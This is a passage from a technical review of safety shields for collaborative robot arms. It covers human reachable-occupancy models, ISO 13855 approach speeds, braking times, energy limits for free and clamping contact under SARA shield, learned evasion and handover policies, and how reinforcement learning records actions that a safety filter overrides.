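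For a hand at rest, the acceleration model gives the smaller region for the first 78 milliseconds, and the speed model gives the smaller one after that. For the torso, with an acceleration limit of 20 metres per second squared, the speed model's region becomes the smaller one after about 0.2 seconds. Each region contains every position that its model's assumptions allow, so only one of them needs to be clear of the robot.

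A third model puts one large ball around each shoulder, with room for a fully stretched arm. With the same maximum speed of 2 metres per second for every joint, this ball always contains the regions from the speed model, so any motion that fails the speed model's test also fails this one. The ball is useful as a quick first test because the program can skip the other models once the robot is clear of the regions in one of them. In an experiment where someone aimed a headbutt at the robot, computing all the models and testing for overlaps took 22 microseconds on average and 98 at most. At that rate, a shield could keep track of several people at once.

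### Which speed limit to assume

The size of these regions depends on the speed limit, and papers from the same Munich group use different values for it. Thumm and Althoff take 2 metres per second from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, a standard on how far from a machine to place light curtains, pressure mats and similar devices. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, cite the same edition for 1.6 metres per second, so the lower figure is not a correction based on newer data. Beckert, Pereira and Althoff had used it years before in *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory*.

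The standard contains both numbers, for different things. A third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), replaced the 2010 one in November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by a maker of safety equipment, gives its main formula as

$$S = K \, T + D_{DS} + Z ,$$

where $S$ is the required distance, $K$ the approach speed and $T$ the time until the machine has stopped. The other terms allow for reaching past a safeguard and for measurement errors and the like. $K$ is 2,000 millimetres per second for hands and arms and 1,600 for walking. If the distance for hands and arms comes out above 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with 1,600, but the result must not fall below 500.

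If the robot takes 0.243 seconds to stop, the required distance before supplements is 486 millimetres at 2,000 millimetres per second and 389 at 1,600. The standard never permits the shorter distance here. If the total with supplements stays below 500 millimetres, the higher speed applies, and if the supplements push it over 500, then 500 becomes the minimum. The lower speed is therefore allowed only beyond 500 millimetres, but a fast shield is meant to let the arm work closer than that. This makes 2,000 millimetres per second the better choice for hands near a robot. The speed is easy to change because TUMcps' *SARA shield*, the group's published code, reads a separate speed limit for each joint of the body from a configuration file.

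People can move faster than either of these speeds. The standard applies only to people aged 14 and over and excludes running, jumping and falling, though it notes that other ways of approaching can be faster. A worker who trips and throws out an arm may move faster than the proof assumes.

Beckert and colleagues checked every motion twice. The first check requires the robot to stop fully before a person moving at up to 1.6 metres per second could reach it. The second uses a larger region, meant to cover all the movements people make near robots, and requires only that no point on the arm exceed a chosen speed when contact becomes possible. That speed could be 0.25 metres per second, the limit in the older ISO rule for reduced-speed operation, although that rule applied only to the tool.

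The second check covers a shorter time, because the arm drops below the chosen speed before it stops. With Thumm and Althoff's limits, the tip of an 80-centimetre arm braking from full speed slows to below 0.25 metres per second after about 0.18 seconds and stops after 0.225. Their shield tests only for the full stop. Adding the second check seems worth the small extra computation, because it limits the damage if somebody moves faster than the standard assumes.

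### How far a hand gets while the arm brakes

Thumm and Althoff limit each joint to 2 radians per second. When braking, it may decelerate at up to 10 radians per second squared, and the deceleration may change by up to 400 radians per second cubed, which is the *jerk* limit. Building up the full deceleration takes 10/400 = 0.025 seconds, and so does releasing it at the end. For a joint turning steadily at speed $v$, with deceleration limit $a$ and jerk limit $j$, the time to stop is

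$$t_b = \frac{v}{a} + \frac{a}{j} = \frac{2}{10} + \frac{10}{400} = 0.225 \ \text{s} .$$

In that time, a hand at 2 metres per second covers 0.45 metres. At 1.6 metres per second, it covers 0.36.

The joint also turns 0.225 radians while the arm brakes, which moves a gripper 80 centimetres from the joint by 18 centimetres. The table accounts for this, the 4-millimetre measurement error, the 10-millisecond delay and two 4-millisecond shield steps. The arm is still moving at its original speed during the second step. The figures are for a hand and gripper moving straight towards each other.

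| Joint speed | Time to stop | Hand's share | Gripper's share | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rad/s | 225 ms | 49 cm | 19 cm | 68 cm |
| 1 rad/s | 125 ms | 29 cm | 5 cm | 34 cm |
| 0.5 rad/s | 75 ms | 19 cm | 2 cm | 21 cm |
| 0.25 rad/s | 50 ms | 14 cm | 1 cm | 15 cm |

Halving the top speed halves the gap, so the shield in effect imposes a speed limit that falls as a person comes closer. Nobody programs this limit explicitly. It arises because an arm that moves too fast fails the test and slows down until it passes again.

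For normal motion, Thumm and Althoff use much gentler limits to spare the joints, with acceleration capped at 2 radians per second squared and jerk at 15 radians per second cubed. Braking that gently from full speed would take 1.13 seconds, in which a person's hand could move 2.27 metres, roughly the whole workspace. The failsafe trajectory therefore uses the hardest braking the manufacturer allows. Römer and colleagues used limits this high even for the intended trajectory of a real Franka arm, with acceleration capped at 10 radians per second squared and jerk at 400 radians per second cubed. Their top speeds were between 1.25 and 2 radians per second.

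On a real six-joint Schunk arm, Schepp and colleagues recorded braking times of 0.187 seconds on average and 0.528 seconds at most. They recalculated the braking time in every cycle from the arm's current speed and acceleration. It is simpler for a shield to always assume the longest braking time, but a hand could cover more than a metre in that time, so the shield would block even the slowest movement when someone was half a metre away.

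### Braking by slowing the clock

Beckert and colleagues describe how to plan a stop that keeps the robot on its intended path. Let $\xi(s)$ be the joint angles that the intended trajectory reaches at planned time $s$. Normally $s$ runs at the same rate as real time, so $\dot s = 1$. To brake, the planner lowers $\dot s$ smoothly to 0, so the robot moves through the same joint angles more and more slowly until it stops. To recover after a failed test, it raises $\dot s$ back to 1.

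Since all the joints share this clock, planning the stop is a problem with one variable instead of six. By the chain rule, the actual speeds and accelerations of the joints are

$$\dot q = \xi'(s)\, \dot s , \qquad \ddot q = \xi''(s)\, \dot s^2 + \xi'(s)\, \ddot s .$$

For a joint turning steadily at 2 radians per second, $\xi' = 2$ and $\xi'' = 0$, so an acceleration limit of 10 radians per second squared means $\dot s$ can fall by at most 5 per second. If the jerk limit is converted in the same way, the clock stops after 0.225 seconds, as before.

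An arm in the middle of a motion rarely turns so steadily. Part of the permitted acceleration then goes into following the path, and only the rest is left for braking. Beckert and colleagues limit the change in the clock's rate to

$$|\ddot s| \le \min_n \frac{a_n - \theta_n}{|\xi'_n(s_0)| + \theta_n (s_1 - s_0)} ,$$

where $a_n$ is the acceleration limit of joint $n$, $\theta_n$ the largest acceleration that the intended trajectory asks of it anywhere, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ the clock readings at the start and end of braking. The minimum means that the joint with the least to spare sets the pace for the whole arm. If Thumm and Althoff's limits go into this formula and its counterpart for jerk, with the intended trajectory using its full 2 radians per second squared somewhere, the stop takes about 0.31 seconds instead of 0.225. A hand covers 62 centimetres in that time. The formula assumes the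 worst acceleration everywhere, even where the arm is coasting, and that is the price of a calculation simple enough to run in every cycle.

Scalera, Giusti and colleagues (2022) also plan stops along the path, and they include the motors' torque limits. In simulations with a seven-joint arm, people and robot worked together more effectively than with a similar method that let the arm leave its path while stopping. This agrees with what Römer and colleagues found when they compared braking with a control barrier function. The drawback is that an arm confined to its path can't dodge, so a moving hand can still hit it after it stops.

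### What the shield guarantees

Beckert and colleagues write the guarantee as a condition that must be true at every moment $t$:

$$\big( \mathcal{O}_{\text{robot}}(t) \cap \mathcal{O}_{\text{person}}(t) = \varnothing \big) \ \lor \ \big( \dot q(t) = 0 \big) .$$

The shield stops the arm before a person can touch it, but the person can still bump into the stopped arm. In Thumm and Althoff's simulation, about one episode in ten ended this way when the animated person walked into the arm, which they count as a "safe collision". That term is reasonable for a smooth, rounded link but less convincing if the gripper holds a knife, since the shield checks how the arm moves and not what a person might bump into.

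The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the arm finishes its task. A stopped arm may start again only if its first small step and the stop after it pass the test. That step is so slow that the arm can stop almost at once, but the measurement error, the delay and two shield steps still require about 4 centimetres between the arm and the modelled hand. The hand is modelled as a ball with a radius of 20.5 centimetres, so the wrist has to be about 25 centimetres from the nearest link. Thumm and colleagues put the closest working distance of such shields at roughly 0.2 metres. If a person stays closer than that, the arm waits until they move away. It can hold out an object for someone to take, but it can't move its gripper to a waiting hand.

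### Learning to get out of the way

If a robot arm only brakes, the person has to avoid contact. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a second policy solely to evade obstacles. Its reward grows with the distance to moving obstacles, fixed obstacles and the arm's own links. Training starts from random, often awkward states so that the policy learns to avoid collisions from almost any state. The same *backup policy* can then protect a robot while it learns any other task.

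The check resembles the shielded trajectory. Before the arm executes an action, a physics simulator runs that action followed by $N$ steps of the backup policy, each lasting 0.1 seconds. If the simulation shows no collision, the arm executes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over for one step. The method has the same inductive structure as braking, but it checks only one possible future, whereas a reachable occupancy covers all of them.

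In one of their test environments, a simulated person kept moving a hand to random points and ignored the robot. The arm's task policy chose random actions throughout.

| Protection | Average time to a collision | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 s | none |
| Braking | 31.9 s | 7.1% |
| Backup policy, looking 2 seconds ahead | 72.3 s | 4.5% |
| The same, with the hand's next movements known | over 2,000 s | 4.3% |

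The learned policy more than doubled the time between collisions and interfered less often. The braking method in the second row came from earlier work by Kiemel's group that considered only fixed obstacles, so that row doesn't test Thumm and Althoff's shield. The count also appears to include hands that ran into an arm already at rest, which would be safe collisions by Thumm and Althoff's definition. The comparison does show that braking alone leaves many contacts that a robot should avoid if it can.

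The last two rows differ because the hand's next movement is unknown. Simulating further ahead doesn't close the gap. With a 3-second simulation, the time to a collision was 64.5 seconds, slightly shorter than with a 2-second one, because a single prediction of the hand's movement is less informative the further ahead it extends. The simulation was also too slow for a real robot, taking almost five times as long as the motion it checked.

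Kiemel and colleagues therefore trained *risk networks* on many simulated escapes to estimate the probability of a collision. The backup policy takes over when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Using the networks cut the computing time to about a fifth of real time. Policies trained with this protection to reach targets beside the simulated person collided every 96 to 191 seconds. Lower thresholds generally meant fewer collisions but also fewer targets reached. In a second task, throwing balls into moving hoops, the trained arm went more than 20,000 seconds between collisions, probably because it could score without going near the hand.

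Even the best reaching result amounts to about 19 collisions an hour, so the method can't be a person's only protection. The risk network can be wrong, and its estimates are based on the simulated people it trained on. A visitor may wave or lean across the table in a way that never occurred in training. Reachable occupancy, by contrast, depends only on a person's speed, not on how they tend to move.

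The learned backup policy helps in situations where stopping doesn't protect the arm. In another environment, someone throws balls at the arm, so no resting position is permanently safe. The arm went 21.3 seconds between hits with braking and 160.3 seconds with the backup policy and a 2-second simulation. The policy also accounts for the whole workspace when it moves the arm, so the arm can retreat from an approaching hand instead of stopping in front of it.

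The two approaches can be combined. The shield can take any intended trajectory as input, including an evasive one from a learned policy, and the arm would still have a verified stop available at every step. The backup policy could then reduce the number of contacts, but a person's safety would no longer depend on whether the policy had learned to avoid them. The evasive motion would need a separate check for collisions with the table and the arm's own links, because it leaves the path that the outer loop approved.

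## Permitting safe contact for handovers and shared work

If a shield always stops the arm before contact, the arm can't take an object from a hand that stays still. When a person holds out a screw on an open palm, the gripper has to come within millimetres of the skin, but the arm stops roughly 20 centimetres away. Taking the screw requires power and force limiting, the mode that allows gentle contact.

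### Slowing to 5 millimetres per second

Human-robot gym uses a contact mode for its two handover tasks and the stopping mode for the other six. The contact mode runs the same reachability check, but if the arm could touch the person, the arm slows to 5 millimetres per second before any contact instead of stopping. Thumm and colleagues say this makes contact painless. The arm may move at full speed whenever contact is impossible.

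At that speed, the gripper takes 20 seconds to move 10 centimetres, which is as long as an episode in Thumm and Althoff's reaching task. The arm also has to slow down as soon as the person *could* touch it, so it may move this slowly for much more than the last few millimetres. This is acceptable for an occasional handover but would be tedious for someone who shares a table with the robot all day.

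### Limiting energy instead of preventing contact

SARA shield, the later method from the same Munich group, lets the arm touch people at higher speeds if the impact would carry too little energy to injure them. It keeps the shielded trajectory, one step of the intended motion followed by a full stop, and changes the test that this trajectory has to pass. For every short time interval, robot link and body part, the program works as follows:

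1. Check whether the link and the body part could touch, using their reachable occupancies. If they can't, this combination passes.
2. If they can, determine whether the link could clamp the body part against the surroundings or another link.
3. Look up the energy limit for that body part, type of contact and shape of link.
4. Calculate the link's kinetic energy and compare it with the limit.
5. Execute the next step of the intended trajectory if every combination passes. Otherwise, follow the last verified braking motion.

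In words, contact must be impossible, or free with an energy below the free-contact limit, or potentially clamping with an energy below the clamping limit. For link $i$ and body part $j$, the condition is

$$\big(\mathcal{O}_{\text{robot},i} \cap \mathcal{O}_{\text{person},j} = \varnothing\big) \ \lor \ \big(\text{free}_{ij} \land T_i < T^{\text{free}}_{ij}\big) \ \lor \ \big(\lnot\,\text{free}_{ij} \land T_i < T^{\text{clamp}}_{ij}\big) ,$$

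where $\text{free}_{ij}$ is true if the program has ruled clamping out. The arm doesn't have to stop completely when a test fails. It brakes until its energy is low enough for the next test to pass, then continues at about that speed.

The kinetic energy comes from the joint speeds $\dot q$:

$$T_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \dot q^{\top} E_i\, B(q)\, E_i\, \dot q .$$

The inertia matrix $B(q)$ describes how the arm's mass is distributed in its current posture, and $E_i$ sets the speeds of all joints beyond link $i$ to zero. For example, if only the last joint of a six-joint arm is turning, a collision with any of the first five links has no energy.

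An energy limit is easier to check in advance than a force limit, because the force depends on the skin's stiffness and what happens after the first touch. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that the equations of motion change abruptly when contact begins, so a single smooth safety function often stops being valid then. SARA shield calculates the energy before contact and needs no model of the contact.

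However, the calculation covers only the robot's energy. When checking whether contact is possible, Thumm and colleagues allow for every movement a person could make, but they assume that nobody actively moves into a hurtful contact. A hand and forearm with an effective mass of 2.6 kilograms carry 3.3 joules at 1.6 metres per second, which is several times the energy the shield allows the robot in a blunt collision with a hand.

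### Ruling out clamping

A hand hit in open space can move away, but a hand flat on a table has to absorb the impact, and the robot arm may keep pressing on it afterwards. The program therefore assumes that clamping is possible if a body part could touch both a robot link and a fixed object, or two links at once. On its own, this rule would be far too strict, because a person working at a table touches the table almost all the time, so three further tests can rule clamping out.

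A gap wider than a body part can't clamp it. Thumm and colleagues take body-part diameters from a German standard on body measurements and use the 95th percentile, so someone has to tell the system if an unusually large person works beside the robot. Two hands can also lie on top of each other, so if the reachable regions of several body parts touch, the program treats them as one part with the sum of their diameters and the lowest of their clamping limits.

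**Direction of motion.** A link can't clamp a hand against the table while all of it is moving away from the table. Let $n$ be the direction pointing straight out of the table, $\dot p$ the velocity of one end of the link's capsule, $\omega$ its rotation and $\ell$ its length plus its radius. The test passes if

$$n \cdot \dot p - \ell\, \| n \times \omega \| \ge \epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ covers errors and changes during the interval. Suppose one end rises at 0.3 metres per second, $\ell$ is 0.4 metres and the link tilts at 0.5 radians per second. Every point then rises at 0.1 metres per second or more. If the link tilts twice as fast, its far end could be descending at 0.1 metres per second, so the test fails. The first version of the paper has a plus sign instead of the minus, which would let the test pass while one end swings down onto a hand. For two links, the test requires them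 to move apart.

Some pairs of robot links can't trap anything because of their shape or joint limits. Many collaborative arms are designed to have such pairs, which the program skips.

Passing any one of these tests is enough. An arm carrying a part across the table, 30 centimetres above someone's hands, can therefore use the free-contact limits, but the clamping limits apply when it descends to put the part down beside a hand.

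### How much more free contact tolerates

The limits for blunt contact come from the industrial robot standard and reflect when people begin to feel pain, while those for sharper shapes come from experiments on animal tissue. *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024) reports 351 clamped impacts on pigs' dew claws, which resemble human fingers, and 117 on chicken drumsticks.

Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied free collisions in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, running 720 tests with two pendulums. One held part of a pig's foot and had the effective mass of a human arm. The other represented a robot of 3 to 9 kilograms and struck the first at up to 2 metres per second. Below 0.5 metres per second, the wedge and the thin metal sheet caused no cuts. The sharpest shape, a pointed corner that the study calls an edge, cut the skin in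 16.7% of impacts with the heavier of the two modelled arms and in none with the lighter.

The table shows SARA shield's limits for a hand. The speeds follow from $v = \sqrt{2T/m}$ with an effective mass $m$ of 4.261 kilograms, which Thumm and colleagues calculated for their Schunk arm at the point of contact in one of their tests.

| Shape that hits the hand | Clamped: limit | Clamped: top speed | Free: limit | Free: top speed |
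|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 0.15 m/s | 2.0 J | 0.97 m/s |
| Edge | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Sheet | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s | 0.9 J | 0.65 m/s |

With sharp shapes, the tolerable energy is 8 to 40 times as high in free contact as in clamping, which corresponds to about 3 to 6 times the speed. Kirschner and colleagues more cautiously report that injuries in free collisions required more than twice the mass and speed of those in clamping.

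The table's energy limit for a wedge hitting a hand is four times the limit for a blunt surface because the blunt limit concerns pain, while the sharp ones concern visible damage to a dead pig's foot. A free collision below the wedge limit may therefore still hurt.

More recent data support treating head-on impacts as the worst case. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated the pendulum tests 1,080 times with glancing blows in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*. The first cuts or abrasions appeared at 0.78 joules for the edge, 1.10 for the sheet and 2.68 for the wedge, all above SARA shield's limits for a free hand. But a few cuts occurred even at the lowest mass and speed, so the true limit for edges may be lower.

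The 2026 database also uses the 5th percentile of the energies that caused injury as its threshold, which does not fully exclude injury. The thresholds apply only to similar contact areas, and human skin probably tolerates no more energy than pig skin does. SARA shield can prove that the arm stays below an energy limit, but whether that limit protects a particular person's skin is an empirical question.

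### Why a simple speed limit is not enough

Suppose the Schunk arm approaches a hand at 0.25 metres per second, a common fixed limit for robots near people. Its kinetic energy is

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4.261 \times 0.25^2 = 0.13\ \text{J} .$$

At 0.5 metres per second, the robot has 0.53 joules of kinetic energy. If the gripper has a sharp edge and the hand is free to move, the slower motion is below the 0.375-joule limit and the faster one exceeds it. If the hand could be trapped against the table, even the slower motion has almost seven times the permitted 0.02 joules.

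A fixed limit of 0.25 metres per second is therefore too fast for a sharp tool above a table and unnecessarily slow for a blunt gripper in open space. Human-robot gym's 5 millimetres per second is safe in this respect, because the arm then has almost 400 times less energy than the strictest limit for a hand allows. It also ignores mass, but mass hardly matters at such a low speed.

The standard's simplified method includes mass, but it uses half the robot's total mass for every contact. Thumm and colleagues cite earlier work by Kirschner's group showing that this is wrong and that the method should instead use the *reflected mass*, which depends on the arm's posture, the point of contact and the direction of the impact.

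The error can be large even for a uniform rod. If a 12-kilogram rod turns about one end, its tip hits like a 4-kilogram mass and its midpoint like a 16-kilogram mass, but the formula gives 6 kilograms for both. When the midpoint is moving at 0.25 metres per second, its impact energy is 0.5 joules, while the formula predicts 0.19.

Using the reflected mass requires knowing in advance the direction from which the link will hit the person. An earlier method by Haddadin and colleagues assumes that this direction is known and that the person is standing still. SARA shield uses the kinetic energy of all the joints up to the link, which is at least as large as the impact energy in any one direction. This can slow the arm more than necessary, but it removes the need to predict the direction of impact.

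### What the energy limits gain

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks at a robot's workbench: stacking blocks, building a tower, solving a puzzle, driving screws and assembling robot modules. Each task lasted three minutes, while the robot stood still. They then simulated a shielded arm moving back and forth between two places on the table during these recordings and measured how much of its motion it completed compared with an unshielded arm.

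| Method | Motion completed, blunt gripper | Motion completed, sharp gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Limit speed by reflected mass | 83.4% | 80.4% |
| SARA shield with clamping limits for every contact | 82.3% | 82.3% |
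| SARA shield | 92.6% | 92.5% |

The third row is the shield from the previous section. Replacing it with SARA shield increases the completed motion by more than half and the average calculation time from 0.15 to 0.41 milliseconds, which is still short enough for real-time use. On the real Schunk arm, with a person working beside it and the program set for a sharp edge, SARA shield completed 93.7% of the motion, compared with 55.9% for the stopping shield.

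The paper attributes the last ten percentage points to distinguishing free contact from clamping. This is puzzling for a blunt gripper, because the two limits are identical for every body part in the revised paper, so the distinction shouldn't help. The simulations may have used the limits from the first version, where the clamping limit for a blunt hit on the hand was 0.12 joules, a quarter of the free limit. The distinction can explain the gain for sharp grippers, because their two limits differ.

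In the clamping tests, the arm pressed on a measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. Thumm and colleagues entered the person's position by hand so that the program would predict clamping. They converted the energy limits for sharp shapes into forces with $F = \sqrt{2KT}$, where $K$ is the stiffness of the body part, and used the standard's force limits for blunt contact. They measured the force five times for each combination of four shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit.

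These results concern the first impact. Afterwards, the motors can keep squeezing a trapped hand even if the arm has almost no kinetic energy. The arm therefore also had a force sensor at its gripper and reacted within 100 milliseconds. At 0.1 metres per second, it could still travel another centimetre in that time. The gripper sensor also doesn't detect the arm's elbow pinning someone to a wall.

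To test free contact, they had the arm hit pendulums of 1.1 to 6.1 kilograms under energy limits of 0.1 to 0.7 joules, and calculated each pendulum's energy from how high it swung. Every measurement was below the limit, and well below it at higher speeds. The paper argues that the robot's energy can't have exceeded the pendulum's, but conservation of energy implies that the pendulum's can't have exceeded the robot's. The experiment therefore confirms that the arm delivered less energy than the limit, but doesn't confirm that the arm's own energy was below it. This matters because the pig-foot thresholds refer to the energy of the moving robot.

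### Learning to touch gently

ContactRL trains a simulated UR3e arm to take small objects from an open palm. The policy's inputs are the gripper's position and velocity and the hand's position, and its output is how far to move the gripper in each direction. Mulkana and colleagues trained the policy with SAC and treated any contact force above 50 newtons as a violation.

The reward combines four terms. One draws the gripper towards the hand and pays a bonus of 500 on arrival, one is meant to discourage jerky motion, and one encourages long steps far from the hand and short ones close to it. The safety term depends on the contact force $F_N$ and the limit $F_\tau$. Mulkana and colleagues write it with separate cases for forces below and above the limit, but both simplify to

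$$r_s = F_\tau - F_N$$

during contact, and it is zero otherwise. Nothing special happens at 50 newtons: going from 49 to 51 costs the policy exactly as much as going from 10 to 12. The final version gives this term a weight of 2, so a touch at 10 newtons earns 580 points from the arrival bonus and the safety term together. A blow at 100 newtons still earns 400, far more than never reaching the hand.

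The policy nevertheless learned to make gentle contact. With only the reaching term, 52% of simulated episodes exceeded the limit. Adding the force term reduced this to 13%, and using all four terms reduced it to 0.2%. The success rate was 87.17% in the results table but 87.7% in the abstract. Two constrained learning methods succeeded less often. CPO succeeded in 33.33% of episodes with a 2.41% violation rate, while SAC-Lagrangian succeeded in 55.60% with the same 0.2% violation rate as ContactRL.

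A violation rate of 0.2% means one hard contact in every 500 handovers. On the real arm, Mulkana and colleagues add a shield that limits the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.30 joules. If the policy commands too high a speed, the shield reduces the speed without changing the direction.

Twelve people took part in 360 real handovers with five objects, and the measured force always stayed below 10 newtons. Participants were told to be cautious and sometimes adjusted their hands to complete the pickup, since the arm ended within a centimetre of the target in only half of its separate reaching trials. The handovers are therefore good evidence that contact is gentle with cooperative people, but weaker evidence that the arm can do the task unaided.

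The shield also relies on a mass of 0.93 kilograms to convert its energy limit into a top speed, which comes to 0.80 metres per second. The paper calls this the end-effector mass, and it seems to leave out most of the arm behind the gripper. If the effective mass were 2 kilograms, the arm would have 0.65 joules of kinetic energy at that speed, more than twice the intended limit and above SARA shield's limit for a blunt hit on the hand. The low measured forces suggest that the policy usually approached much more slowly than the shield allowed.

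A learned force limit makes contact gentle in situations the policy has practised, and the policy can adapt its whole approach to the task. An enforced energy limit also holds when the policy makes a mistake, provided that the mass, sensors and thresholds are right. During training, only the enforced limit protects a person. The two limits work well together because the shield rarely has to intervene when the policy already approaches slowly.

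## Training the policy when its actions are overridden

When a safety function overrides an action, the robot makes a different movement from the one the policy proposed. The designer has to decide which of the two movements to record for the learning algorithm. This choice affects how well the policy learns its task and how often it triggers the safety function later. It does not affect safety, because the safety function works regardless of what the policy learns.

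### Four ways to record one step

Krasowski and colleagues compare four kinds of record. Each contains the state before the step and the state the robot actually reached, but they differ in the action and the reward.

In the earlier example, the joint accepts actions from −1 to 1, and any action above 0.2 would push the gripper into the table. The policy proposes 0.5, and the robot executes 0.2 after projection. The reward is −1 because the gripper has not reached its goal, and the designer has chosen a penalty of 0.1 for every intervention.

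| Record | Name in the literature | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | naive | 0.5 | −1 |
| Proposed action with penalty | adaption penalty | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Executed action | safe action | 0.2 | −1 |
| Both, as two separate records | both | 0.5 and 0.2 | −1.1 and −1 |

When the safety function replaces a proposed action of 0.5 with 0.2, an algorithm trained on the proposed action alone learns that 0.5 has the same result as 0.2. This is correct for a robot with that safety function attached, but it does not teach the policy to prefer 0.2. Adding a penalty for overridden actions does, but the policy then maximises the task reward minus the penalties. Recording the executed action describes the physics correctly but provides no information about 0.5.

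On-policy algorithms need the proposed action. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse, and the calculation assumes that the policy itself drew the action. For a bell-shaped policy with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a recorded action $x$ pushes or pulls on the mean with a strength proportional to

$$\frac{|x - \mu|}{\sigma^2} .$$

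Suppose $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.2. An action one standard deviation from the mean has a strength of 5, and the projected action 0.2 has a strength of 7.5. If the robot instead executes a random replacement action of −0.7, the strength is 30, so one overridden step can outweigh several ordinary ones.

Off-policy algorithms such as SAC can use the executed action, because they learn a *critic*, a network that estimates the return of any action in any state, and it can be trained on actions the policy did not choose. But if the buffer holds only executed actions, the critic has no data on the proposed actions that were overridden, and its estimates for them are unreliable. If it overestimates the return of one, the policy keeps proposing that action, the safety function keeps overriding it, and no record corrects the estimate. Storing one record with the proposed action and another with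 the executed action provides the missing data.

Masking mostly removes the choice between training on the proposed action and training on the executed one. If the actions come from a short list, the two are the same. If they are continuous, the mask changes nearly all of them, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that storing the changed action makes learning inconsistent.

With an inner-loop shield, there is no single executed action to store, because the arm may brake and speed up several times within one RL step and its final position depends on what the person did meanwhile. The natural choice is then to store the proposed action, and a penalty can be applied only if the environment signals that the shield intervened. Hindsight experience replay, which Thumm and Althoff used, recalculates the reward of every copied step for a new goal, so the copies lose the penalty unless the program stores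 it separately and subtracts it again. Without that correction, four copies per step would leave four fifths of the records without the penalty.

### Which records trained best

In the quadrotor task of Krasowski and colleagues, training on the proposed action with a constant penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, averaged over five algorithm variants. This was true for both replacement and projection, and the average reward exceeded that of the unprotected policies.

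Storing the executed action, alone or together with the proposed one, helped training only with projection and made it worse with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes the action more than projection does, so the policy is less likely to have produced the stored action. They found the effect especially strong with PPO, which fits the calculation above. Two of the five variants were PPO, so the average probably understates how well storing the executed action works with SAC.

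They recommend using the penalty where possible, and using the executed action only with off-policy algorithms. They also warn that on other tasks the penalty may need more careful tuning or could fail altogether.

Training the policy on its proposed action without a penalty worked much worse with projection than with replacement because of how projection treats unsafe proposals.

### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

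Storing the proposed action effectively makes the safety function part of the environment, so the policy learns in an environment where some actions have different effects than they would without the safety function. The alternative is to make the safety function the last layer of the policy, as OptLayer does, and compute gradients through it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in theory and in simulation.

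For a policy that outputs a single action $a = \pi(s)$ with no randomness, the critic $q$ shows which way to change the action, and the training algorithm changes the network's weights $\theta$ accordingly. With the safeguard in the environment, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[ \nabla_\theta \pi(s) \; \nabla_a q(s,a) \big] .$$

With the safeguard $\Phi$ in the policy, the critic sees only the executed action $a^\varphi = \Phi(s,a)$, and the chain rule adds a factor:

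$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[ \nabla_\theta \pi(s) \; \nabla_a \Phi(s,a) \; \nabla_{a^\varphi} q(s,a^\varphi) \big] .$$

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. For some algorithms, training is also identical. A2C, an on-policy relative of PPO, samples its actions from a stochastic policy and learns only the value of each state. Its value function doesn't take the executed action as an input, so both arrangements produce the same updates.

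*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that training under a safety filter doesn't lower final performance if the filter is permissive enough. In its simulations, SAC with a filter did as well as ordinary SAC, and sometimes better. This condition is hard to meet near people, because a shield that accounts for every possible hand movement also rejects many harmless robot motions.

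#### The missing gradient

The two arrangements differ for policies without randomness, and both have a problem that Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*, in which projection maps many unsafe proposals to the same executed action. In the earlier example of a link near a wall, the policy proposed turning the shoulder and elbow by 0.1 radians each, and projection changed this to (0, 0.05). It would also have changed (0.08, 0.09) or (0.2, 0.15) to (0, 0.05). All three proposals lie on one line at right angles to the edge of the safe set.

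Now suppose the best action is to back away from the wall with (−0.04, 0.03), which lies further along the same line. The policy should move its proposal toward it, but neither arrangement provides a gradient in that direction.

With the safeguard in the environment, every unsafe proposal on the line earns the same return. A critic that has learned this correctly is flat along the line and has no slope to follow. With the safeguard in the policy, the loss comes from the extra factor. The limit in the example has the direction $g = (0.8, 0.4)$, and the derivative of the projection is

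$$\nabla_a \Phi = I - \frac{g g^\top}{\|g\|^2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} , \qquad \nabla_a \Phi \; g = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

This multiplication discards anything the critic has learned about moving along $g$. If the projection lands on a corner of the safe set where two limits meet, the gradient for a two-joint arm is zero.

The loss of gradient is worse when the safeguard is part of the policy, because the safeguard's derivative is exact and can be exactly zero. A critic is a neural network fitted to limited data, so it is rarely completely flat, and its errors can leave a slope that leads the policy out of the flat region.

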